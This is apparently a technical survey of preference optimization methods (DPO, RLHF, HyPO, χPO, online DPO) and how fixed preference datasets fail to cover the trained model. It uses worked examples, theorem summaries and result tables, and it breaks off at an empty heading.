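# Online, iterative and hybrid preference optimization as remedies for limited data coverage

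## How a fixed preference dataset can fail to cover the trained model

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A human or machine annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones. This stage normally follows pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning on example answers. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely.

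*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced this pipeline with a single loss function. The method, DPO, needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the language model during training. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of generated text and matched or beat it on summarization and single-turn dialogue.

Developers usually collect preference comparisons before training, and the dataset then stays fixed while the model changes. After some training, the model may favour responses unlike any in the dataset, and the comparisons provide no direct evidence about whether those responses are good. Online, iterative and hybrid methods try to fix this by drawing new samples from the model while it trains. How well they work depends on how the fixed dataset fell short, which can happen in several ways.

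### From comparisons to the DPO loss

A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to each response y given a prompt x. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term borrowed from reinforcement learning. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning.

The standard assumption about the annotator is the Bradley–Terry model. Every response has a hidden reward r\*(x,y), and the annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

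P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r\*(x,y₁) − r\*(x,y₂) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Equal rewards give even odds, and a reward difference of about 1.1 gives odds of three to one.

The aim of training is a policy with high reward that stays near the reference:

J(π) = E[ r\*(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π.

The KL divergence here is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over responses drawn from π, the policy in training. Many authors call it the reverse KL, to distinguish it from the version that averages over the reference's responses. The weight β sets the price of moving away, so a small β lets the policy move far. This objective has an exact solution:

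π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r\*(x,y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimum is therefore the reference reweighted, with a factor for each response that grows exponentially in its reward. A response to which the reference gives probability zero stays at zero, however good it may be.

Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around. Solved for the reward, it reads r\*(x,y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on the difference between two rewards, so the awkward term with Z(x) cancels, and a policy can be fitted to the comparisons directly. For a comparison in which y⁺ beat y⁻, the DPO loss is

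−log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ).

Each of the two terms β log(π/π_ref) acts as an implicit reward, and training widens the gap between the preferred response's reward and the rejected response's. DPO has no separate KL penalty. The penalty remains only through the log-ratios, which DPO evaluates only on responses in the dataset.

### Coverage as a bound on probability ratios

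Coverage is how well a dataset represents the responses of another policy. Researchers usually measure it with the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which assumes that the reference policy generated the responses in the dataset. If another model generated them, its probabilities belong in the denominator. A ratio of 100 means the policy is 100 times as likely as the data source to give a particular response, so errors on that response that look negligible in the data can matter 100 times as much when the policy is used.

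Conditions on this ratio differ in which policies they apply to. Global coverage requires the ratio to be at most a constant C_glo for every policy and every response, which in effect means that the reference gives every response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. Local coverage requires a bound C_ε only for policies in a KL ball of radius ε, meaning those with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε, and C_ε depends on ε. Single-policy coverage requires a bound only for the optimal policy π\*. Some definitions bound the average ratio instead of the maximum, but the ranking of the conditions is the same.

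Global coverage is a very strong requirement when the responses are all possible strings of text. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) described it as hard to expect enough coverage from a predetermined dataset when training state-of-the-art models. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) examined how much of this coverage DPO needs.

### Three responses, two of them in the data

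Song and colleagues base their negative result, Proposition 4.1, on a case with no prompt and only three possible responses. The reference produces y₁ and y₂ but never y₃. For example, suppose β = 1, the reference is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ three times out of four. With rewards of 0.405 for y₁ and −0.693 for y₂, the constant Z equals 1 and the optimum is (0.75, 0.25, 0).

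The policy (0.679, 0.226, 0.095) gives each of the two familiar responses about a tenth less probability than the optimum does, and moves the lost mass to y₃. The odds between y₁ and y₂ are still three to one. Every comparison in the dataset is between those two responses, so the DPO loss depends only on their odds, and this policy has exactly the same loss as the optimum. Unlike the optimum's, however, its reverse KL is infinite, because it gives y₃ almost 10% probability and the reference gives it zero. J(π) is therefore minus infinity.

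The table adds a more extreme policy and shows what happens if the reference gives y₃ one chance in a million.

| Policy (y₁, y₂, y₃) | Average loss when y₁ meets y₂ | Reverse KL, reference gives y₃ zero | Reverse KL, reference gives y₃ one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.5, 0.5, ≈0) | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimum (0.75, 0.25, ≈0) | 0.562 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Shifted (0.679, 0.226, 0.095) | 0.562 | infinite | 1.12 |
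| Far shifted (0.03, 0.01, 0.96) | 0.562 | infinite | 13.1 |

The policy in the last row almost always gives a response that nobody has judged, yet its loss on the data is as low as the optimum's. Song and colleagues' result does not require such an extreme policy. They assume that DPO's implicit rewards are close to the true rewards on the reference policy's responses, with no common shift allowed except within the error. This is more than DPO's loss can guarantee. The policy (0.679, 0.226, 0.095) meets this stricter condition with an error of 0.1 on each response, and it still fails. They prove a similar result for identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss.

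The infinity is somewhat suspect, because a language model normally gives every string at least a tiny probability. Two later papers on DPO variants even define the DPO objective as infinitely bad for a policy outside the reference's support, which rules out the literal counterexample. But the problem remains, with finite values, if the reference gives y₃ a probability of one in a million. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons contains 20,000 responses, and there is about a 98% chance that none of them is y₃. In that case, the training loss is the same for the shifted policy as for the optimum. Even the expected loss over infinitely many comparisons differs by only about 0.00001 if y₃ is as poor a response as y₂. Under the same assumption, the objective J is about 0 at the optimum, −0.14 at the reference and −1.07 at the shifted policy. Training can therefore reach the best attainable loss and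 still produce a worse model than the one it started from.

The shifted policy has a loss of about 11 on a comparison in which y₁ is preferred to y₃, roughly twenty times the average for an ordinary comparison, so even a few such comparisons would count heavily against it. The dataset almost never contains one, although the shifted policy would produce y₃ in about one of every ten responses.

### What the theorems guarantee, and for whom

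Global coverage turns out to be enough for DPO as well as necessary. If the implicit reward has mean squared error ε_DPO on responses drawn from the reference, Song and colleagues show (Theorem 4.1) that

J(π\*) − J(π_DPO) = O( C_glo · √ε_DPO ).

For RLHF with a reward model they obtain a bound of the same shape with the local constant in place of the global one (Theorem 4.2):

J(π\*) − J(π_RLHF) ≤ O( C_ε · √ε_reward ), with KL radius ε = 2R′/β.

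Here R′ is the largest absolute value of the learned reward, and the radius comes from a lemma showing that the KL divergence of the RLHF policy never exceeds 2R′/β. The result depends on the assumption that the reward is bounded. If a reward model gave y₃ an unbounded score, RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO. Song and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that practitioners routinely clip or normalize rewards, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no such natural limit on responses outside the data.

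When the reference policy gives y₃ a probability of exactly zero, every policy with finite KL divergence from it does the same, so the local constant is at most 2 while the global constant is infinite. The gap is much smaller when that probability is one in a million. With R′ = 1 and β = 1, the KL ball has radius 2, and some policy in it puts nearly 18% of its mass on y₃. The local constant is then about 179,000 and the global one is a million, so the bound is useless for both methods. RLHF itself still does far better than its bound, because with those settings a wrong reward can raise the probability of y₃ by a factor of at most e², a little over 7.

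That protection weakens quickly as β falls. Suppose β = 0.05 and the reward model is right about y₁ and y₂ but wrongly gives y₃ the maximum score of 1. The RLHF policy then puts about 23% of its probability on y₃. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence can still allow an exponentially large probability ratio, and they conjecture that single-policy coverage would not be enough for RLHF.

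Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, went further and argued that the KL penalty itself is too weak. They attribute the damage more to algorithms that use the data badly than to information missing from the data. Their offline method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, and clips the result. The number of comparisons it needs grows with single-policy coverage only. However, the proof assumes that differences in implicit reward are bounded over all responses, including those absent from the data. The shifted policy in the example has a ratio of about 95,000 on y₃ and would violate any moderate bound. Policy drift can therefore be addressed without fresh samples, but an offline guarantee still needs some constraint on unseen responses. Such a guarantee also extends only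 to matching the best policy that the data cover well.

Proposition 4.1 is a worst-case result. It shows that at least one policy that is accurate on the data is terrible, but not whether training would find it. In the three-response case, ordinary gradient descent from the reference would not find it if each response had its own free parameter, because a comparison between y₁ and y₂ would raise one parameter, lower the other by the same amount and leave the third unchanged. Real networks share parameters among responses, so an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of many other responses. Whether those changes do harm is an empirical question.

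### Two meanings of "online"

The word "online" can refer to sampling from the current model during training or to obtaining new preference labels on those samples, and researchers often don't distinguish between the two.

RLHF in the theorem above samples responses from the current policy throughout training but collects no new preference labels. It trains its reward model on the same fixed comparisons that DPO uses. Sampling still helps because the reverse KL is an average over the policy's own responses. In the example, one in ten samples from the shifted policy is y₃, with a log-ratio of about 11.5, so a KL estimate from the policy's samples soon reveals the drift without anyone judging whether y₃ is good. An estimate from the dataset's responses would not detect it.

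Other methods combine both practices. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual protocol. In each round, the current policy produces two responses, a human or a stronger model picks the better one, and the pair is added to the dataset for the next update. Only these methods add new information about rewards. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) notes that even this usage is loose, since most such methods collect their labels in batches after each update and some mix in responses from other models.

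RLHF gets its better guarantee from keeping the policy close to the reference policy. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) confuses the two practices when it attributes the separation between DPO and PPO to exploration, arguing that online methods generate their own data and can therefore discover good responses that the dataset did not cover. The theorem does not show this. A reward model trained on fixed labels has learned nothing about an uncovered response. In the example, the RLHF policy gives y₃ zero probability, and it would do so even if y₃ were the best response.

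### Three different shortages

"Poor coverage" can therefore stand for quite different troubles.

**Drift** occurs in the three-response example when the policy moves to responses about which the dataset has no evidence. Several papers attribute it to the form of the loss. *C2-DPO* (2025) points out that minimizing the loss imposes only one constraint on two probabilities, the winner's and the loser's, so both can rise or both can fall. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls this likelihood underdetermination and explains why both are more likely to fall. Once the gap between winner and loser is wide, the gradient becomes small, and nothing pushes the two probabilities back up if other updates have lowered them.

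This also happens in experiments. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that the loss depends mainly on driving the rejected response's probability towards zero, almost regardless of the chosen response's, and that probability shifts to responses outside the training distribution. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) reports the same shift and notes that the extrapolation may produce good or bad responses.

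Shifting probability to responses outside the dataset can be good. Song and colleagues give a second three-response example in which the responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), the reference gives each a probability of one third, and the policy must be a softmax of a linear function of the features. Suppose the dataset compares only y₁ with y₂, and annotators prefer y₂ three times out of four. With β = 1, fitting those comparisons gives y₁ a probability of about 8%, y₂ 23% and y₃ 69%. Both compared responses, including the preferred one, have become less likely, but y₃ is the best response if the reward is linear in the features. A drop in the probability of both compared responses therefore doesn't by itself show that training failed. That depends on whether the model generalizes correctly from the compared responses to the others, which can't be checked with a fixed dataset.

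**Thin data** do contain the responses that the optimum favours, but only in small numbers. For example, the reference might produce one response 94% of the time and ten others about 0.6% of the time each, while the optimum would use all eleven about equally. A thousand comparisons would then include each of the ten rarer responses about 13 times, whereas an even sampler would produce each about 180 times. With enough comparisons, any sensible method will still reach the optimum, but Kim and colleagues prove a limit on how fast. For every method that learns only from pairs drawn from the reference, the worst-case KL divergence between the optimum and the learned policy shrinks no faster than C/n, where n is the number of comparisons and C is a coverage constant that can grow exponentially with the distance between reference and optimum. Changing the loss function cannot overcome this limit,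 because the limit concerns the information in the labels.

**A missing good response** is the extreme case, in which the reference produces the best response so rarely that it never appears. Fresh samples do not fix this if they come from a policy that started at the reference. Xie and colleagues prove this for a case with only two responses. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference from which online DPO, with new samples and new labels in every round, has a constant probability of staying at least 1/8 short of the optimal objective for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. The policy never samples the good response, so annotators cannot prefer it. Xie and colleagues call this conceptually distinct from the lack of on-policy sampling that others had blamed for DPO's weakness, because the algorithm here samples on-policy throughout and still fails.

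Thin data and a missing response differ in degree, and the number of samples determines which of them a developer faces. Kim and colleagues put the boundary at a sample count roughly equal to the coverage constant. With fewer samples, the main concern is whether the good response appears at all, and with more, it is how fast the error falls. Drift is a separate problem because it can occur even when the dataset covers the optimal policy well, as in the first example, where the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probability to the reference policy's is only 1.5.

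The remedies address different coverage problems. A KL penalty on unlabelled samples, as in the hybrid method HyPO of Song and colleagues, limits drift but adds no information about rare responses. New labels on the model's own responses can correct drift and add data in the region the policy has reached, provided that is the right region. If it is not, the policy can be directed there by a bonus for untried responses or by a sampler that draws some responses from a source other than the current model. The theory behind the bonus relies on coverability, which is the coverage that the best possible data distribution would give for a whole class of policies.

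## Keeping the existing labels and restraining the policy

The cheapest remedy for drift is to keep the existing comparisons and hold the policy near the responses they describe. This approach assumes that the old labels are good enough as long as the policy stays where they are informative. Song and colleagues restrain the policy by sampling responses from it during training and penalizing its distance from the reference policy. Other researchers argue that a better offline loss can restrain the policy without sampling.

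### From a KL radius to a penalty

Song and colleagues' Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) gives DPO the bound on reverse KL that RLHF already has. An ideal fix would restrict DPO to policies with a reverse KL below 2R′/β.

This filtered version of DPO has a guarantee of the same shape as RLHF's (Theorem D.1):

J(π\*) − J(π_HyPO) ≤ O( C_ε · √ε_HyPO ), with ε = 2R′/β.

Here ε_HyPO is the mean squared error of the implicit reward differences on pairs from the reference. The proof uses the fact that every policy is the exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective for its own implicit reward, because DPO defines that reward by inverting the formula for the optimum. A policy's shortfall from π\* is therefore at most the average error in the implicit reward difference between a response from π\* and a response from the policy itself. The dataset limits this error only on the reference's own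 pairs, but a policy inside the ball makes no response more than C_ε times as likely as the reference does, so the error grows by at most that factor.

Nobody can list all the policies of a neural network, so Song and colleagues restate the filter as a constrained problem:

minimize L_DPO(π) subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

They then move the constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ:

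minimize L_DPO(π) + λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

They call the two forms equivalent, citing the standard optimality conditions for constrained problems, but this may not hold for a neural network, whose training problem is not convex. They also don't know R′ in advance, so they choose λ by hand. In practice, the constraint has no effect on policies inside the ball, whereas the penalty applies to them too and keeps the result slightly closer to the reference than π\* is. The theorem covers only the constrained form. In the three-response example, the shifted policy has the same DPO loss as the optimum but a much larger reverse KL, so any positive λ ranks it lower.

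### A penalty built for its gradient

Each training step uses two batches. The first contains labelled comparisons from the dataset, on which the algorithm computes the ordinary DPO loss. For the second, the current policy writes responses to prompts from the same dataset, and nobody judges them. The algorithm needs only their probabilities under the policy and the reference. It adds to the DPO loss λ times the sum, over these responses, of

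log π(y|x) · sg[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, an instruction to treat the bracket as a fixed number during differentiation.

This product is a poor estimate of the KL divergence, but it has the right gradient. For a single prompt, the reverse KL is the sum over all responses of π(y) · log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ). The product rule gives

∇KL = Σ ∇π(y) · log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y).

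The second sum equals Σ ∇π(y), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. In the first sum, ∇π(y) can be written as π(y) · ∇log π(y), which turns the sum into an average over the policy's own responses:

∇KL = E[ log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) · ∇log π(y) ], with y drawn from π.

Differentiating the product with its bracketed factor held constant gives the quantity inside this average. Differentiating the plain log-ratio on the sampled responses would add noise but no restraint, because its gradient, ∇log π(y), averages to zero. That calculation holds the samples fixed, so it leaves out the main effect of an update, which is to change the responses the policy will draw next time.

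A gradient estimate from single samples is noisy, so Song and colleagues drew two responses for each prompt and subtracted each response's log-ratio from the other's (REINFORCE leave-one-out). The penalty then lowers the probability of whichever response has moved further from the reference and raises the probability of the other.

### What the penalty changed on summaries and chat

The main experiment, from 2024, used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. Song and colleagues fine-tuned two Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on human-written summaries. They then trained each with DPO and with HyPO for one pass over about 93,000 comparisons. GPT-4 judged the summaries of 600 validation posts. The figures are means over three random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

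| Model and method | Win rate | Reverse KL | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, DPO | 42.17% (2.5) | 44.90 (1.29) | 0.16 (0.05) |
| 1.4B, HyPO | 46.44% (2.39) | 27.07 (2.34) | 0.37 (0.05) |
| 2.8B, DPO | 44.39% (0.4) | 68.95 (3.08) | 2.43 (0.10) |
| 2.8B, HyPO | 50.50% (1.89) | 48.98 (4.23) | 2.51 (0.13) |

KL clearly drops, by 40% for the 1.4B model and 29% for the 2.8B model. The gains in win rate are less certain. With three seeds, the 4.3-point gain at 1.4B is only about twice its standard error, though the 6.1-point gain at 2.8B is more than five times its standard error.

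The theorem's radius probably had nothing to do with HyPO's gain. At 2.8B, HyPO's summaries had an average reward-model score of 2.51. If that score is on the theorem's scale, R′ was at least 2.51, and with β = 0.05 the radius was at least 100. The DPO policy, with a KL of 69, was already within that radius. HyPO's gain came from a tighter restraint than the theorem requires.

The penalty was also very weak. Song and colleagues set λ to 0.0001, so cutting the KL from 45 to 27 lowers the training objective by less than 0.002, while the DPO loss starts at 0.69. Such a large drop in KL under such a small penalty suggests that the DPO loss barely differed between policies near the reference and policies far from it, as the coverage argument predicts.

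They also trained the 2.8B model for five epochs, far longer than usual, and measured the reverse KL on 300 validation posts. HyPO stayed closer to the reference than DPO throughout. Reverse KL is the quantity that HyPO penalizes, so this shows that the penalty keeps working under heavy overtraining, but not that the summaries stayed good.

Song and colleagues found that HyPO's win rates were still lower than those published for PPO on the same task, although HyPO needs neither a reward model nor the value network that PPO trains alongside the policy. They acknowledge that their theory may not explain all the gains from online RLHF, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better than an implicit one. If so, restraining the policy accounts for only part of PPO's advantage.

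The results of the chat experiment are harder to interpret. Song and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned for conversation, and trained only its last four layers on the UltraFeedback comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with those of a baseline model, the win rate corrected for answer length was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which rates two-turn conversations out of ten, the starting model scored 8.10, DPO 7.75 and HyPO 8.09. HyPO thus avoided DPO's decline but did not improve on the starting model. On five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the three models' averages were within half a point of one another.

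HyPO's chat run also had a length penalty, which the DPO run lacked. It added 0.02 per token to the log-ratio, or 10 for a 500-token answer. The KL penalty may therefore not explain all of the gains on AlpacaEval. The published scores also don't include the spread across seeds.

### How much a bounded KL still allows

Song and colleagues calculate how much more likely a response can become when the policy's KL from the reference is bounded. If the KL is ε, a response that the policy gives with probability p can be about exp(ε/p) times as likely as under the reference. At a KL of 27, the lowest in the summarization runs, a policy could always give one response that has a probability below 1 in 500 billion under the reference.

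The same figure can also come from an unremarkable policy. The summaries in those runs had at most 53 tokens, and over that length a KL of 27 means each chosen token has become about 1.7 times as likely. The average KL alone doesn't show which has happened.

An example with four responses, from Huang and colleagues, shows the damage this can do. The reference policy gives a safe response, with reward ½, half the time. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons in the dataset. One has reward 1 and the other 0. A common but poor response, also with reward 0, has the remaining probability. The learner knows all of this except which rare response has reward 1.

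With n = 1,000, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and then the learner has to guess. If it guesses wrong and β = 0.05, the DPO policy puts 96% of its probability on the bad rare response and 4% on the safe response. Its average reward is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy.

HyPO does no better in this case. The failed policy has a reverse KL of only 7.1, and the radius is 40 if R′ = 1, so it would pass the filter. The penalty doesn't help for any λ either, because at a given β the example allows just two policies, one for each guess, and by symmetry they have the same KL. Standard RLHF with the same wrong guess would produce the same bad policy.

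### A stronger penalty inside the loss

Huang and colleagues respond by replacing the KL divergence with one that penalizes the ratio itself. They ask how far an error in the learned reward can grow when the policy moves away from the data. Let C^π be the average of π/π_ref over the policy's own responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average error under π ≤ √C^π · (root-mean-square error under π_ref).

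The average ratio is therefore the natural thing to penalize. Up to constants, it is the chi-squared divergence, D = ½(C^π − 1).

The penalty grows in proportion to D, but the possible error grows only with its square root, so the penalty exceeds the error once a policy has moved far enough. If the root-mean-square error on the data is e, the objective can overrate a policy by only about e + e²/β. Researchers call this approach pessimism because it lowers a policy's score by as much as its estimated reward might be wrong.

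To turn this into an offline loss, Huang and colleagues penalize both divergences with weight β. The optimal policy then satisfies

r\*(x,y) = β · φ( π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + Z(x), with φ(z) = z + log z.

As in DPO, the term Z(x) cancels when the formula enters the Bradley–Terry model. The loss for one comparison is

−log σ( clip[ β·φ( π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β·φ( π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] ).

This method, χPO, clips the difference to between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible true reward. It keeps the logarithm because, with the chi-squared penalty alone, the optimum can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and the reward formula then no longer holds. Any positive weight on the logarithm prevents this without changing the guarantee.

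Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are about 485 million and 21. In the four-response example, after the same wrong guess, χPO puts 99% of its probability on the safe response and 0.5% on the rare bad one, and its average reward is 0.497.

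The general guarantee (Theorem 3.1) compares χPO with any other policy π. With n comparisons and probability 1 − δ, its expected reward falls short of π's by at most the order of

V · e^(2R) · √( C^π · log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and V bounds the differences in implicit reward. This single-policy guarantee has a catch. Developers can reach the rate only by tuning β to C^π, which they do not know. With a β chosen blind, the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of C^π.

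Such strong restraint also limits improvement when the reference is far from a good policy. Limiting the ratio of a whole response to 21 limits its log-ratio to about 3, while the policies in the summarization runs of Song and colleagues had average log-ratios between 27 and 69. At this β, a response that the reference gives once in a million could rise only to about one in 48,000, even if the labels clearly showed it was the best. A smaller β relaxes the limit but weakens the pessimism.

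### Supervised and forward-KL terms

A simpler offline remedy is to keep DPO's loss and add the supervised fine-tuning loss, −γ log π(y⁺|x), which rewards the policy for giving the preferred response a high probability. *3D-Properties* (2024) explains why this makes training more stable. The gradient of the supervised term has size γ/π(y⁺|x), so the preferred response can keep gaining probability after DPO's gradient has become small.

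Some versions apply the supervised term to responses from the reference instead. This penalizes the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference's responses. Only the −log π term depends on the policy, so raising the policy's probability on those responses lowers the forward KL. A developer can estimate the forward KL from old data, without sampling from the policy.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO controls the forward KL no better than the reverse KL. Suppose β = 1, the reference gives one response a probability of one in 160,000, and DPO overrates that response's reward by 20. The mean squared error on the data is only 0.0025, yet the forward KL is about 8, because the policy gives that response almost all its probability.

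A forward-KL term would penalize a collapse on that scale, but it is much less sensitive to small shifts of probability. It limits how much probability leaves the responses in the data, and hardly depends on where that probability goes. If the policy moves a tenth of its probability from familiar responses to ones that the reference almost never gives, the forward KL rises by about 0.1, whether the new responses have a reference probability of one in a million or one in a trillion. The reverse KL rises more in the second case.

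*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) interprets the supervised term theoretically as a guard against the worst reward function consistent with the data. In its tests on a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters, the combined loss scored 49.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 45.3% for plain DPO and 45.4% for the starting model. It beat DPO by 3.4 points on easy science questions, and the two methods scored the same or nearly the same on harder science questions and basic programming problems. These tests measure skills that preference training might damage, but they provide little evidence about whether people would prefer the answers.

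The single-policy guarantee for the supervised term assumes a convex class of policies, in which the model can represent any mixture of two policies. Neural networks do not generally meet this assumption, because a mixture of two networks' output distributions may not be one that a third network of the same size can produce. Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee fails without convexity, using a construction like the four-response example. It fails there because neither rare response is in the data, so the supervised term provides no information about which one to trust.

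### Whether offline restraint works in practice

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. They varied β and the number of epochs, and ran three seeds for each setting. The table shows win rates with standard errors.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
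| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

In the first row, which is the usual setting for DPO, the two methods perform about the same. χPO does better when the settings are bad. With β = 0.005, DPO's summaries almost never win, while χPO's still win about half the time. A developer who tuned DPO well and stopped training early would have gained little from switching to χPO, at least on this task. The comparison also favours χPO somewhat, because at the same β it adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. These win rates can't be compared with HyPO's because the judge and the models were different.

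Two years later, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) published an independent comparison in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They trained models on UltraFeedback and measured how often the trained models' answers beat the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, χPO won 70.7% of the time and DPO with a supervised term won 69.7%, a difference well within the error. On a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 82.8% and 72.4%, which fits the theoretical case for χPO. However, each figure comes from that method's best epoch, so it hides any decline later in training, which these methods should prevent. The comparison did not include HyPO.

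Barla and colleagues also make the more basic objection that the guarantees for χPO and for the supervised term require knowing which distribution produced the responses in the dataset. The proof for χPO assumes that the reference policy produced them. UltraFeedback's responses came from a pool of language models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot compute. Because the responses came from other models, keeping the trained policy close to the reference does not necessarily keep it close to the data.

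This objection applies beyond the two methods they tested. HyPO's theorem makes the same assumption about the source of the data, and its chat experiment also used UltraFeedback. The summarization experiments don't satisfy this assumption either. The Pythia models cannot have written the summaries in the TL;DR comparisons, which OpenAI collected years before those models existed. The theorems therefore do not directly explain the measured gains, though the gains may be real.

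The paper's own method, PEPO, bases its pessimism on disagreement among several adapters. It splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains a small DPO adapter on each. When generating an answer, PEPO gives each response roughly the lowest probability that any adapter assigns to it, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A response that one adapter favours by accident therefore loses most of its weight. PEPO won 76.1% of the time on the Llama model and 87.2% on the Mistral model, ahead of both rival methods.

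PEPO's guarantee holds without knowledge of the data source, but it assumes a table with a separate entry for each prompt and response. The bound grows with the number of possible prompts and the square of the number of possible responses, so for text it is too large to guarantee anything. The large experiments combined the ensemble members token by token, an approximation that the theorem does not cover. Barla and colleagues list a guarantee for general policy classes with an unknown data source as an open problem.

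Other work also uses fixed preference data. *SquareχPO* (2025) adapts χPO to private and corrupted labels, and *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes another regularizer. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) acknowledges evidence that online training often gives better results, but argues that offline methods beyond the original DPO are still worth studying.

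### What the old labels leave out

None of these restraints adds labels, so the lower bound that Kim and colleagues prove for offline learners applies to HyPO, χPO and PEPO. In the four-response example, χPO avoids the bad rare response only by avoiding both rare responses, so it ends with an average reward of about ½ even though a response with reward 1 is available.

The single-policy guarantee also depends on the Bradley–Terry model. Real preferences can be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and no hidden reward can describe such a cycle. A sensible goal then is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough to find one. They construct two problems such that every offline method fails by a fixed margin on at least one of them, however many comparisons it has. Knowing that a policy is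 unbeaten requires data on the responses that might beat it, which good coverage of that policy alone does not provide.

A few labels on the right responses can help more than any penalty. In the four-response example, an annotator who compared the two rare responses would prefer the good one 73% of the time. A majority vote over eleven such comparisons would identify it about 95% of the time, whereas a thousand comparisons drawn from the reference had included neither response. The failed DPO policy would produce one of the two in nearly every sample. HyPO already samples from the policy at every step, and Song and colleagues mention that a developer could also collect preferences on those samples.

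## Labelling the model's own responses: online and iterative DPO

Unlike HyPO, online DPO has an annotator judge the policy's samples, so each batch adds new information about which responses are good. Before DPO existed, Anthropic and Meta ran similar loops with PPO, training early versions of Claude and Llama 2 on human comparisons collected roughly every week from the latest model. DPO versions of these loops followed in 2023 and 2024.

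### The training loop

Each pass through the loop has four steps:

1. Draw a prompt and sample two or more responses to it from the current policy.
2. Have a person, a reward model or another language model compare the responses and name a winner y⁺ and a loser y⁻.
3. Update the policy with the ordinary DPO loss on the new pairs.
4. Return to the first step with the updated policy.

In the three-response example, about 170 of every 1,000 pairs sampled from the shifted policy compare y₃ with one of the other two responses. If annotators dislike y₃, one batch of labels gives the shifted policy a very high loss. If they like it, the same labels support keeping its probability high, whereas a KL penalty would lower that probability either way.

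Sampling from a new policy doesn't change the target of training, because Bradley–Terry preferences depend only on the rewards, not on which model wrote the responses. With a fixed reference and enough labels on every response, the DPO loss has its minimum at π\* for any source of pairs. The source only affects how precisely the labels identify that minimum. Kim and colleagues' convergence theory for on-policy DPO starts from this observation.

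A change in the model's weights now affects the loss in two ways, through the probabilities in the formula and through the responses that the model will sample. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, ignored the second effect when computing the gradient and treated each sampled pair and its label as fixed data. Each update is an ordinary DPO update on a dataset that changes as the model does.

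### An early guarantee for old and new labels together

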